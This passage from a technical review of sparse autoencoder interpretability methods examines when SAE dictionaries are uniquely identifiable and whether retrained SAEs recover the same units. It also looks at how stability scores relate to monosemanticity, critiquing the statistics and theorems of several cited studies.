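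If strengths cannot be negative, every activation vector lies in the cone formed by the units' directions. When only one unit is active, the activation vector points along that unit's direction. If every unit is active alone on some input, and no direction is a non-negative combination of the others, the edges of the cone formed by the data are exactly the units' directions. The analyst can then recover the dictionary by finding those edges.

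In the earlier example, where one property never occurs without the other, the non-zero activation vectors were (1,0) and (1,1), and both {d₁, d₂} and {d₁, d₃} reconstructed them. The edges of the data's cone are along d₁ and d₃, so the anchor method picks the second dictionary. It cannot pick d₂ because no input activates d₂ alone. Adding a single input at (0,1) moves the edge from d₃ to d₂ and puts d₃ inside the cone. The reliability of the result therefore depends on the range of inputs.

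Even when anchor inputs identify every direction, other activation vectors may decompose in more than one way. For example, the directions (1,0,1), (0,1,1), (−1,0,1) and (0,−1,1), before scaling to length one, are the four edges of a cone, so anchor inputs would identify all of them. But (0,0,2) is the sum of the first and third directions and also of the second and fourth.

An SAE that keeps exactly 64 units active on every input has no anchor inputs, so a tester can at best look for inputs on which one unit supplies most of the total activation. Wide dictionaries may also have no edges to find. When random directions outnumber the dimensions by well over two to one, they almost certainly surround the origin, so each can be written as a non-negative combination of the others. Only the limit on the number of active units can then rule out the alternatives. Even when the encoder activates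 a single unit, another combination may fit equally well.

### Units that respond to a single word

A single-token feature is a column of the response table whose large entries all belong to one word. Such a feature does not necessarily have an anchor input, which is a row with only one non-zero entry, because other units may well be active on the same word.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, searched 3.9 million features across six language models. For each feature, they took the 20 strongest activations and applied three criteria:

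- The strongest activation must exceed the next by at least 30% of its own value (the gap ratio).
- At least 60% of the 20 places must go to the same word, ignoring capitals (lexical purity).
- The token must be a complete word, not a fragment.

In GPT-2 Small, 364 features met all three criteria. Dropping the complete-word criterion raised the number to 4,227, while stricter limits of 40% and 70% lowered it to 148. The 364 are 0.12% of all 294,912 features. Cho and colleagues report 1.48% because they divide the count from all 12 layers by the number of features in one layer. About 91% of the 364 are in Layer 0, where they make up 1.35% of the features.

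The gap criterion is questionable. By the published formula, a feature that responded equally strongly to every occurrence of its word would have a gap ratio of zero and fail. The cut-off is also lenient, although Cho and colleagues call it conservative because it is well below 0.77, the 99th percentile of their random null. Random activations exceed any cut-off below that point more than 1% of the time. The purity criterion gives better evidence that a feature belongs to one word.

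They also report that single-token features almost never fire together, with a Jaccard index below 0.001. We should expect this of units that respond to different words, and even two unrelated units would have an expected index this low if each fired on less than 0.2% of tokens. More surprisingly, these features have relatively similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.103 in GPT-2 Small's Layer 0, against 0.022 for other features. The largest cosine must be at least the average, so the coherence test cannot guarantee unique decompositions for more than five active units. Units that are easy to distinguish by their responses can therefore still have relatively similar directions.

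How many such features a tester finds depends on the SAE as well as the model. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, which covers 3.5 million features in five models, reports a roughly 46-fold difference in Layer 0 between two families of SAEs at comparable scale. Cho and colleagues also report a 46-fold gap, but they attribute the near-zero count in one family to converting its activation function, which changed the distribution of activation strengths. When they instead searched that family for directions aligned with individual words, they found 2,872 candidates in one model, each of which fired on its word at least once in 4,096 sequences.

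Looser concentration on a few tokens is much more common. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found it in 30% to 78% of top-ranked features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. For the same model and layer, concentration was generally higher on one dataset than the other, so a feature may seem to respond narrowly partly because of the text used to test it.

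### Why rare units look unique in small samples

Suppose two units each fire once in 10,000 tokens on average, and half of each unit's firings coincide with the other's. Their true Jaccard index is one third, high enough to suggest a close relationship. But they fire together only once in 20,000 tokens on average, so a sample of 10,000 tokens has about a 61% chance of containing no joint firings, which would make the measured overlap zero.

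More generally, if two units fire together on a fraction c of inputs, the probability that they never fire together on n independent inputs is about e^(−cn). To have a 95% chance of seeing them fire together at least once, we need about 3/c inputs, or 60,000 in this example. We need more for a usable estimate of how often they fire together. Even with 600,000 inputs, we would expect them to fire together only 30 times, and the random error in that count would be nearly 20%.

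The problem gets worse as dictionaries get wider. In the 34-million-unit SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found that about 65% of the units never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. Fewer than 300 units were active per token, so the other 35% each fired, on average, at most about once in 39,000 tokens. In a sample of 128,000 tokens, the size Mendoza-Smith used, an average unit from this group would fire about three times, so most pairs would show no overlap whether or not they were related.

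The tester should exclude units that never fire and report how many there were. Their columns are identical, since they contain only zeros, but their Jaccard index (0/0) and correlation are undefined. It also makes sense to set a minimum number of firings for the remaining units, and to compare each unit's firings with random sets of the same size.

Small samples have the opposite effect on top-activating sets, because each unit's top k inputs are drawn from fewer inputs. With 1,000 images, about 23% of random pairs of 16-image sets would share at least one image. A small sample could therefore make the same two rare units look unique by their firing sets but related by their top-activating sets.

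## How to check whether retraining finds the same units

The tests so far take a dictionary as given, but two different dictionaries can each decompose the same vectors uniquely, as the example with d₂ and d₃ showed. In a layer with H dimensions, any H directions at right angles to each other decompose every vector uniquely, and so does any set made by rotating them all together. These dictionaries all have a coherence of zero, so coherence can't be used to choose between them. Sparsity might be, because a vector that is a combination of three units in one dictionary may be a combination of hundreds in a rotated one.

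### When the data determine the dictionary

Suppose two units are active at a time and every pair of units occurs on many inputs, at varying strengths. The vectors that combine units 1 and 2 lie in one plane, and those that combine units 1 and 3 lie in another. The two planes meet only along d₁, the direction of unit 1, so an analyst who has found both planes can recover d₁ even if unit 1 is never active alone. But if unit 1 occurs only with unit 2, the analyst has only one plane that contains d₁, and many pairs of directions within it would fit the data.

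Hillar and Sommer (2015) proved a general version, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) restates it for SAEs. Let C be the number of ways to choose K units from N. There is a set of K·C² sparse codes such that, if two dictionaries both give unique K-sparse codes and both exactly reproduce the vectors built from this set, they contain the same units, apart from order, sign and length.

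The number K·C² comes from a counting argument. If K·C vectors all combine the same K units, a rival dictionary has only C sets of K units to build them from, so at least K of the vectors must share a set. If the strengths are varied enough, those K vectors determine the subspace they lie in, and both dictionaries must contain units that span it. Repeating this for all C sets requires K·C² vectors, and the intersections of the subspaces then give the individual directions.

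For 4,096 units with 40 active, the setting Nelson and colleagues used, this requirement comes to about 4 × 10¹⁹⁴ vectors, far more than any real dataset contains. They trained on 512 million. Far fewer vectors than the theorem requires can be enough in practice. For 16 units with three active, it requires 940,800, but Song and colleagues trained a TopK SAE on 50,000 synthetic vectors of this kind and recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97.

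The theorem also assumes exact reconstruction. Song and colleagues argue that it applies to a TopK SAE if the reconstruction error is close to zero on sufficiently varied data and the encoder passes a round-trip test, in which decoding a code and encoding the resulting vector returns the original code. If the encoder passed exactly, no two codes could produce the same vector, because the encoder returns only one code for each vector.

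However, a one-pass encoder cannot achieve an exact round trip if it has more units than dimensions and K is at least two. Each unit's score is a weighted sum of all the active strengths, so it always equals that unit's own strength only if the other units contribute nothing. At most H units can be separated this cleanly in H dimensions. In an earlier version of the paper, *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argued that TopK training directly optimises for the theorem's conditions. The 2026 version requires only an approximate round trip and presents agreement between runs on real activations as evidence rather than a guarantee.

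### Matching the units of two training runs

Since nobody can verify the theorem's conditions on real data, the tester has to retrain and compare:

1. Train at least two SAEs on the same data with the same settings, changing only the seed, the number that determines the random starting weights.
2. Scale every direction to length one and compute the cosine between each unit of one run and each unit of the other.
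3. Pair the units one to one so that the total of the paired cosines is as large as possible. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing.
4. Report the mean cosine, the share of pairs above a stated cut-off and the full distribution.
5. Run both SAEs on new inputs and check whether paired units fire together.

The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total cosine similarity. Suppose unit a₁ has cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with b₁ and b₂, while a₂ has cosines of 0.8 and 0.1. Pairing the closest two first matches a₁ with b₁ and leaves a₂ with b₂, for a total of 1.0. The Hungarian algorithm matches a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁, for a total of 1.6. A simpler method, which gives each unit its nearest neighbour, would assign b₁ to both a₁ and a₂.

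In practice the difference is small. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) got essentially the same share of matched units either way. The algorithm is also fast enough to be practical. Song and colleagues used it to match 65,536 units in a few hours on a multi-core processor.

The tester also has to decide whether to ignore signs. If strengths can be negative, d and −d are the same unit, so the tester should use the absolute cosine. With the usual ReLU and TopK encoders, a direction and its opposite respond to different inputs, so the signed cosine is safer.

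The seeds are worth checking, because they may be the same. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. They suspect that the shared seed contributed to the good matches another group reported between SAEs on neighbouring layers.

A common cut-off is a cosine of 0.7, which is strict compared with chance but lenient as a definition of "the same unit". Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one nearest to a given direction typically has an absolute cosine of about 0.15. But a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46°, so two units could each match a third and still be at right angles to each other.

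### How many units come back

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 units each on the output of one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They matched units between the two SAEs once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions, and counted a unit as shared if both methods matched it to the same unit with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the units were shared. The figure was 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 units trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger language model.

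They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. On average, about 35% of an SAE's units had no match in any of the other eight. If every unit had an independent 58% chance of going unmatched in each comparison, only about 1% would have gone unmatched in all eight. Evidently the same units tend to go unmatched repeatedly, while others reappear reliably. The units that matched in all eight were mostly the ones that fired most often, although some unmatched units also fired frequently.

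A unit without a good match in another run is not necessarily noise, since many unmatched units had clear meanings. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each unit, then scored how well the explanation separated text that activated the unit from text that did not. One unit responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865, compared with an average of 0.72. The unit paired with it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and an unrelated explanation. Units shared by more runs did have higher scores on average.

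A single SAE therefore misses units that another run would find and that people could describe. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the space of activation vectors, but that researchers should not treat its units as a complete list of what the model uses. Their data most directly support the point about completeness. The experiment does not rule out that the units found in every run reflect something about the model.

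The share fell as the dictionary got wider or K got larger, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with a penalty on total activation agreed more than TopK SAEs did.

### Whether better training solves the problem

Song and colleagues accept that runs often disagree but argue that good training choices can make them agree much more. Their measure is the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), the average absolute cosine after the best one-to-one matching:

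PW-MCC = (1/N) · max Σ |cos(aᵢ, b_π(i))|

where π assigns each unit aᵢ of one run a different unit of the other, and the maximum is over all such assignments. A score of one means that the dictionaries are identical apart from order and sign.

In one experiment, researchers trained seven kinds of SAE with 16,384 units on Pythia-160M. For each kind, they kept the settings that gave the highest PW-MCC. TopK SAEs reached about 0.80, which is a score achieved with careful tuning, not what a typical SAE would get.

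An average cosine of 0.80 could come from 80% of the units returning exactly and the rest being at right angles to their partners, or from every unit being about 37° off. Song and colleagues' results are closer to the first case, with about 83% of pairs having a cosine of at least 0.58 and 2% falling below 0.2, which is roughly what chance would give. The improvement on Paulo and Belrose's 42% is therefore probably not just due to the different measure. But their dictionary was also half as wide as Paulo and Belrose's and came from a different part of the model, so the improvement can't all be attributed to tuning.

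Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU SAEs, while Paulo and Belrose found the reverse on GPT-2. Rare units may explain part of the disagreement. Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs had many units that seldom fired and matched poorly, which lowers an average over the whole dictionary. Even in their TopK SAE, the rarest group of units had a mean cosine of 0.51, against 0.96 for the most frequent. A tester should report results by firing rate, because a good average can hide rare units that change from run to run.

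Matching directions also tended to have similar explanations. When a language model rated the similarity of each pair's explanations from 1 to 10, pairs with a cosine of at least 0.58 averaged 8.3 and the least similar pairs averaged 1.7.

PW-MCC may be low even when each run finds most of the true directions. Song and colleagues generated data from 80 known directions and trained SAEs with 160 units. The learned units matched the true directions with an average cosine of 0.95, but the PW-MCC between runs was only 0.77. The first score covers only the 80 best-matching units, while the second covers all 160, so each run could have found nearly every true direction and used its remaining units differently. With 800 true directions and only 80 units, the scores fell to 0.75 and 0.60, respectively.

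Chance scores can also be high in small synthetic tests. In the experiment with 16 directions in eight dimensions, a ReLU SAE scored 0.63 against the true directions. The published formula gives a score of roughly 0.6 for two random sets of 16 directions in that space.

### When the directions are stable but the codes are not

Two runs can learn similar dictionaries and still activate different units on the same input, so Nelson and colleagues compare both the dictionaries and the active units. They match the dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm and report the mean absolute cosine between matched units. They then use the same pairing to compute the overlap in active units, as in their synthetic experiment.

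For an ordinary TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, the mean cosine was 0.81 but the overlap in active units was only 0.40. With 40 units active in each run, that means the runs shared about 23. So although the dictionary was fairly stable, over 40% of the units in one SAE's explanation of a word would be missing from the other's.

Their identifiable SAE (iSAE) makes three changes to the TopK design. It allows negative strengths, so that one unit can serve for both a direction and its opposite. It adds a training penalty that pushes directions active together closer to right angles. In a further version, a multistep encoder revises its choice of active units five times, taking into account the units it has already selected. The table adds these changes one at a time, for Pythia-160M and for the image model DINOv2:

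| SAE | Pythia error | Pythia directions | Pythia active units | DINOv2 error | DINOv2 directions | DINOv2 active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| With negative strengths | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| With penalty (iSAE) | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| With multistep encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

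(Error is the squared reconstruction error on inputs of length one. "Directions" is the mean cosine between runs, and "active units" is the overlap.)

Allowing negative strengths improved stability the most on Pythia, where it raised the number of shared active units from about 23 to 31 out of 40. However, no version improved on TopK in both reconstruction and dictionary stability. The multistep encoder had the lowest error but made both stability measures worse. On Pythia, though, its activation strengths differed less between runs than TopK's.

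These gains are much smaller than on synthetic data, where the multistep version agreed almost perfectly across runs. The synthetic test was unusually favourable to the new design because it used 4,096 directions whose strengths were negative as often as positive. An SAE restricted to positive strengths would have needed 8,192 units, but it had only 4,096.

Orthogonal matching pursuit raised the overlap on synthetic data, but on real activations from Pythia and DINOv2 it lowered the overlap for every version in the table, for instance from 0.63 to 0.40 for the Pythia SAE with negative strengths. A better search for the active units therefore does not reliably remove the instability. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training is the remaining obstacle for the multistep version, since its encoder can achieve lower error than the others.

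### When the width or the data change

Changing the number of units is a stricter test than changing only the seed. Leask and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Other researchers cite the paper for feature splitting, in which several narrower units in a wide SAE replace one broad unit from a small SAE. According to Paulo and Belrose's summary, the paper also shows that a "meta SAE" can break an SAE's units down into more specific ones. If units split in these ways, a unit can be stable across seeds at one width without being a basic part of the representation.

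Splitting can also leave gaps in what a general unit detects. In Paulo and Belrose's example, a unit for words starting with L may not activate on "lion" when there is also a separate unit for "lion".

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer a more optimistic account. They assume that a model's vectors really are sparse combinations of M underlying directions, with at most K active, and that the inputs explore every set of K in enough ways. They prove that any rival dictionary that reproduces all the vectors exactly must then be the same dictionary if it has

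- the same number of units and the same K,
- a smaller K, or
- fewer units and less than twice the K.

Using even one fewer unit would therefore require at least twice as many active units. This result is broader than Hillar and Sommer's, which compares dictionaries of the same size and sparsity. But it assumes that the underlying directions exist, so we can't use it to show that they do.

To make the theory testable, Peng and colleagues ask what an SAE would learn if it had too few units to represent every direction. They prove that it recovers the most common directions if its error is within a constant factor of the best possible and any two directions sometimes occur apart. The SAE is guaranteed to recover a direction that is active often enough compared with the combined frequency of all the directions that do not fit. They tested three predictions of this result on two text-embedding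 models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, using SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 units.

The first prediction was that many units of a small SAE would reappear in every larger one. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 units had a match in all five larger SAEs, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Comparing activations instead of directions gave matches in all five for 60% to 66% of the units.

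They also predicted that SAEs trained on different data would share units. Across five training sets, 26% to 59% of SAE directions matched. As a baseline, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance. At most 15% of PCA directions matched, with a median of 1%. PCA is a fairly easy baseline to beat, because its directions change whenever the balance of the data changes.

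The third prediction was that a large enough SAE would contain both broad units and their narrower versions. Peng and colleagues tested this on word prefixes, places and biological species. At every level of each hierarchy, the best units matched the labels most accurately in the SAEs with about 65,000 or 131,000 units. The unit for words starting with "a" got worse as the SAE grew and then recovered. This dip disappeared when they gave the smaller SAEs the same K (the number of active units allowed) as the largest ones, so some feature splitting may result from setting K too low.

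This is good evidence against the view that widening an SAE simply replaces its units with narrower ones. It supports the theory less decisively, because the theorem guarantees far fewer persistent units than the experiments found. If the frequency of the nth most common direction falls as 1/n², the guaranteed number grows only with the square root of the width. For 4,096 units, the theorem guarantees 64, up to an unknown constant, whereas about 2,900 persisted. Other explanations for stable units could also predict high persistence. The tests covered embedding models, which summarise a whole text in one vector, and the results may differ for the internal layers of a language model.

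The results are compatible with Paulo and Belrose's finding that agreement falls as SAEs get wider. If wider SAEs add rare units faster than they recover common ones, the number of stable units can grow while their share of all units shrinks.

Matching directions alone can also be misleading when units form a hierarchy. Suppose a French legal unit fires only when a French unit does, and their directions, d₂ and d₁ respectively, are at right angles. A dictionary containing d₁ and d₂ − 2d₁ can reconstruct the same vectors with positive strengths by using more of d₁. Both units still fire on exactly the same inputs, but the second direction has a cosine of only 0.45 with d₂. A seed test with a cut-off of 0.7 would miss this match, whereas a comparison of firing sets would find it.

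### What the theorem on threshold SAEs shows

Hu and colleagues claim a guarantee for SAEs with a threshold, such as JumpReLU. They assume that each activation vector is a sparse combination of elements of a true dictionary D. They set the decoder to D and the encoder weights to DᵀS, where S is the matrix of the atomic inner product. Under the limits on coherence and strengths described earlier, a threshold then picks out the active units, and they conclude that the SAE reconstructs every vector exactly and identifies the units.

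The proof sets suitable weights by hand, which shows that they exist but not that training would find them, or that no other dictionary could do equally well. In the two-dimensional example from the beginning, whose only non-zero vectors are (1,0) and (1,1), two dictionaries do equally well. With the dictionary of d₁ and d₂, the theorem's encoder gives the scores x₁ and x₂. With the dictionary of d₁ and the diagonal d₃, it gives x₁ − x₂ and √2x₂. With a threshold of 0.5, either dictionary reconstructs both vectors perfectly. Each dictionary also has a coherence of zero in its own atomic inner product, so the theorem applies to both.

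The last step of the proof has a separate problem. Suppose two units with a cosine of 0.03 are both active at strength 1. Each unit's score includes an extra 0.03 from the other, so both scores are 1.03 and the reconstruction is 3% too long. The error is the same whenever these two units are active at these strengths. Hu and colleagues treat the cosines as random numbers centred on zero and appeal to the law of large numbers. That supports a claim about the average error across many units, but the theorem states that every vector is reconstructed exactly.

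The error can be small in practice. For ten equally strong units with cosines typical of random directions in 2,304 dimensions, it would be about 0.4% of the vector's squared length. A corrected theorem could therefore guarantee approximate reconstruction, but it would not show which dictionary training finds.

Hu and colleagues started the encoder and decoder from separate random weights, and after training the two were related in roughly the way the theorem describes. This shows that the two halves of an SAE fit together, but not that two SAEs learn the same units. They also argue that ReLU SAEs cannot identify the units because ReLU has no threshold. However, an ordinary ReLU encoder can have a negative offset, which switches off low scores but reduces the others by the same amount. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* keeps the argument for thresholds and uses BiJumpReLU.

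Nelson and colleagues' theorem addresses retraining more directly because it compares any two SAEs. It requires low error on almost every input, and directions that are active on the same input must be nearly at right angles. Units must also occur in varied combinations and at varied strengths, much as in the example with intersecting planes. The dictionaries and codes then agree approximately, apart from order and sign, and the difference shrinks to zero as the error does. But on real activations, their SAEs left 15% to 24% of the squared length unexplained, so a guarantee for very small errors is of little use for them.

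Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, consider a classifier whose labels depend on sparse underlying variables through a smaller set of measurements. They prove that if those measurements determine the sparse variables uniquely and the network has enough dimensions, then the part of a perfectly trained network's activation vector that affects its output also determines them uniquely. This gives a reason why activation vectors might have unique sparse decompositions, which Hu and colleagues assume. Recovering the variables still requires knowing the directions, so it depends on dictionary learning succeeding.

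Hu and colleagues' own SAEs would be good candidates for a seed test because they leave only about 0.1% of the variance unexplained on the names used for training. That brings them much closer to the low-error condition in Nelson and colleagues' theorem. Training one for a layer of Gemma-2-2B took about 24 hours on a single consumer graphics card, so a second run with a new seed would be practical.

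## Whether uniquely identified units are easier to interpret

A perfect uniqueness score would be of limited use to interpretability researchers if nobody could say what the units meant. Hu and colleagues argue that a unit can be monosemantic, or have one settled meaning, only if no other unit or combination of units could take its place. A unique decomposition does not guarantee this, because a well-defined unit may follow distinctions that people don't make.

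In their earlier paper, Hu and colleagues argue that neurons are polysemantic because stability is necessary for monosemanticity and neurons have very low stability scores (an average q\* of 0.5%). Even if stability is necessary, this conclusion doesn't follow, because a low q\* means that a dictionary falls far short of the coherence condition, which is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. There are also counterexamples to the claim that monosemanticity requires stability.

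### Clear meanings without uniqueness

Suppose a dictionary has a unit d₁ for French text, and we add an exact copy, d₁′. The vector 2d₁ can now also be written as d₁ + d₁′ or 2d₁′, so it no longer determines which units are active. But if the encoder activates both copies on French text and on nothing else, each copy has one clear meaning. Units can therefore be monosemantic without being uniquely identified.

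Trained SAEs contain pairs that come fairly close to this. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe two features from a TopK SAE with about 65,000 units, trained on Pythia-160M. One fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". Their directions have a cosine of 0.74, so the coherence condition can guarantee uniqueness in this dictionary only when a single unit is active. Yet both features are easy to name. In the sample, they fired 316 and 57 times, and only seven times together.

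The two features also have nearly the same effects, even though each responds to its own kind of word. Zhang and Wang added each direction, scaled to the same length, to activation vectors from 18 prompts on which neither feature was active. Both additions made the model more likely to continue with the word "aim", by similar amounts, and the two sets of effects had a cosine similarity of 0.94.

Neurons are another counterexample, because a low q\* can't be what makes them polysemantic. To compute q\* for neurons, Hu and colleagues treat each neuron's contribution to the layer's output as a direction. In Gemma-2-2B, 9,216 neurons contribute to an output of 2,304 dimensions, so the output can't have a unique decomposition into neurons unless few are active. But the list of neuron activations that produces this output always has exactly one decomposition into neurons. Whether the decomposition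 is unique therefore depends on which description is used, while each neuron responds to the same inputs in both.

Uniqueness still guarantees something weaker that a researcher needs, which is that all the sparse codes that fit a vector have the same meaning. In the earlier example, the French, legal and French legal units may each be perfectly monosemantic, but (1,1) still has two readings, and a researcher who trusts the encoder's choice may be describing the encoder more than the network. Uniqueness is not necessary to avoid this problem, however. With two copies of the French unit, the code is not unique, but the ambiguity is harmless because every decomposition leads to the same reading.

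### Uniqueness without meaning

The other half of the claim holds up, as the rotated sets of orthogonal directions show. They decompose every activation vector uniquely, and their q\* is 1 even if every unit is active on every input. They also qualify as atoms, which is Hu and colleagues' name for units that reconstruct the activation vectors well and meet the uniqueness condition, since the definition sets no particular limit on K.

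But a random rotation mixes a little of every original coordinate into every unit, so there is no reason to expect the inputs that activate a unit to share anything a person would recognise. Neither property therefore implies the other, and experiments are needed to find out whether units from more stable dictionaries tend to be easier to interpret.

### How strong the measured link is

Hu and colleagues measured the link on Wikipedia text, names of people and other entities from Wikidata, and images from LAION-COCO. They used three language models for each kind of text and two image generators, for eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they trained five SAE designs at several layers or stages of image generation, producing 225 SAEs in total.

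They drew 10 units at random from each SAE and, for each unit, up to 10 of the inputs that activated it. A unit's monosemanticity score is the largest share of these inputs that have one specific meaning in common. For example, if seven of ten image patches show wristwatches and the other three are unrelated, the score is 0.7. Loose associations and categories as broad as "words" don't count.

For text, a language model judged the size of the largest group, and people checked its answers and corrected those they disagreed with. For images, people did all the scoring. Hu and colleagues then compared the average scores with q\* using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two measures put everything in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated:

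| Comparison | Points | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations of dataset, model and SAE design | 40 | 0.71 |
| Wikipedia only | 15 | 0.74 |
| Wikidata only | 15 | 0.79 |
| Images only | 10 | 0.95 |
| Within one model and dataset | 15 or 30 | 0.37 to 0.93 |

The correlation was positive in all eight combinations of model and dataset, which would be unlikely if the two scores were unrelated. Its size is much less certain. Even with 30 points, a correlation of 0.37 has a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.65. Each point in the comparisons within a model is an average over only 10 units, out of more than 200,000 in a language-model SAE. If the scores of individual units have a standard deviation of 0.3, that average has a standard error of about 0.09. Such random error usually weakens a correlation, so the true correlation could be stronger than the measured one.

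The 40 points are also less independent than they look, because they come from only five SAE designs. BiJumpReLU SAEs had an average q\* above 0.98 in all eight combinations, while the two designs with a fixed K of 50 never exceeded 0.54. Any other difference between these designs that affects monosemanticity would therefore produce a correlation between monosemanticity and q\*.

One such difference may come from the scoring rule. A unit that fires on only one input automatically scores 1, because a single input always forms a coherent group. If a unit has fewer than ten inputs available, Hu and colleagues score it on those, and they mention no minimum. A unit that fires several times within one image has a similar advantage. In one of their examples from the image generator FLUX.2, a unit's activating patches all came from the same region of a single image.

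This advantage is probably larger for the designs with high q\*. Each Wikipedia SAE for Gemma-2-2B was trained on 300,000 activation vectors. The TopK SAEs used about 16% of their units, and each unit in use fired an average of roughly 430 times. The BiJumpReLU SAEs used about 91%. If ten of their units were active on each vector, a unit in use would have fired only about 15 times on average, and the rarer ones fewer than ten times.

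Even with ten inputs, the score is hard to interpret without a proper chance level. In their earlier paper, Hu and colleagues mark 0.1 as the level of random guessing, but 0.1 is the lowest possible score for ten inputs. If inputs fell into 20 equally common categories, ten random inputs would score about 0.22 on average. A unit with two equally common meanings would average about 0.62, which is similar to the score of a unit that has one meaning on about 60% of its inputs and fires at random on the rest, so the score can't be used to tell these two kinds of unit apart.

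The judges may introduce further error. Whether rivers and cities form one specific category is partly subjective, and the language model gave only a number, with no explanation to check. The description of the manual checks doesn't mention hiding the SAE design from the people scoring. If they knew the design, their expectations could have influenced borderline cases.

### Sparsity could explain both scores

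Sparsity directly affects q\*, since the coherence threshold depends on K. Hu and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Wikipedia text with two values of K. In the table, R² is the share of the variance in the activation vectors that the units reproduce:

| Model | K | q\* | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 50 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 | 0.93 | 0.79 |

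Lowering K from 50 to 20 roughly doubled q\*. Very little of this increase comes from what the SAEs learned, since q\* for random directions in Gemma-2-2B would also rise from about 0.37 to 0.78.

Sparsity plausibly affects monosemanticity too. An encoder that can activate only 20 units has to drop the weakest activations. Weak activations often don't fit a unit's main meaning, as Elhage and colleagues found in some of their toy neurons. Hu and colleagues sample from all the inputs that activate a unit, including those that activate it weakly, so removing these should raise the unit's monosemanticity score. In that case, q\* and monosemanticity would rise together even if uniqueness had no effect on meaning.

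Hu and colleagues also look at the correlation separately for each SAE design. This removes the differences between designs, and in the TopK SAEs it also holds K fixed. But once K is fixed, q\* barely changes within a model. Across six layers of Gemma-2-2B, the 95% interval around the TopK average of 0.39 was ±0.01, which leaves almost no variation in q\* for measuring a correlation.

The earlier paper has a similar problem. Hu and colleagues found that atoms were more monosemantic than neurons or the features of publicly available SAEs, based on scores that GPT-5.2 assigned and people checked. But the three kinds of unit differ in sparsity and training data as well as in q\*. The atoms came from SAEs trained on the same set of entity names used in the test, while the public SAEs were trained on general text.

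For now, q\* seems to predict reasonably well which existing SAE designs have clearer units, but it would be risky to assume that anything that raises q\* will also make units clearer.

### Atoms are narrower than human categories

A unit can be monosemantic without matching any category that people use. Hu and colleagues tested this with HowNet, a database in which experts describe words and phrases using about 2,500 basic units of meaning called sememes, such as "district", "morning" and "capital". They kept the 2,135 sememes that had at least two English entries.

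Hu and colleagues trained a BiJumpReLU SAE on every layer of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using the vectors for about 123,000 HowNet entries. On average, these SAEs had a q\* of at least 0.998 and an R² of at least 0.993. For each sememe, they searched all layers for the atom whose activating entries best matched the entries that carry the sememe. They measured the match with F1, which combines precision (the share of the atom's entries that have the sememe) and recall (the share of the sememe's entries that activate the atom). They then added atoms one at a time, as long as F1 improved.

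| Model | Best atom: precision | Best atom: recall | Best atom: F1 | Combination: F1 | Atoms in combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 62 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 58 |

(All values are averages over sememes.)

Only about 1% of sememes matched a single atom, and most needed more than six. The result for single atoms is convincing because the search favoured good matches by picking the best of roughly four to six million candidates per model, and F1 still averaged only about a third.

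The results for combinations are harder to judge. Suppose every entry activates some atom that responds to just one other entry. The search could then cover any arbitrary set of entries by choosing one such atom for each. At least half of the entries that activate the chosen atoms would belong to the set, giving an F1 of at least 0.67. The search accepted atoms with a precision of 0.5 and allowed up to 800 of them, so its limits permitted this for all but the largest sememes.

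Hu and colleagues argue that the search procedure isn't responsible, because F1 was almost unrelated to how widely the chosen atoms were spread across layers. But that doesn't show how well the search would do on meaningless sets, which one could test by running it on random sets of entries of the same sizes.

Some combinations are clearly better than this strategy could produce. In Gemma-2-9B, 28 atoms covered 1,050 of the 1,076 entries for "district" with no wrong entries, or more than 37 entries per atom. Mistakes in HowNet also lower some scores. For the same sememe in Gemma-2-2B, the combination included 36 entries that HowNet doesn't list, and people judged 24 of them to be missing annotations. But such errors are far too few to explain why single atoms miss about three quarters of a typical sememe's entries.

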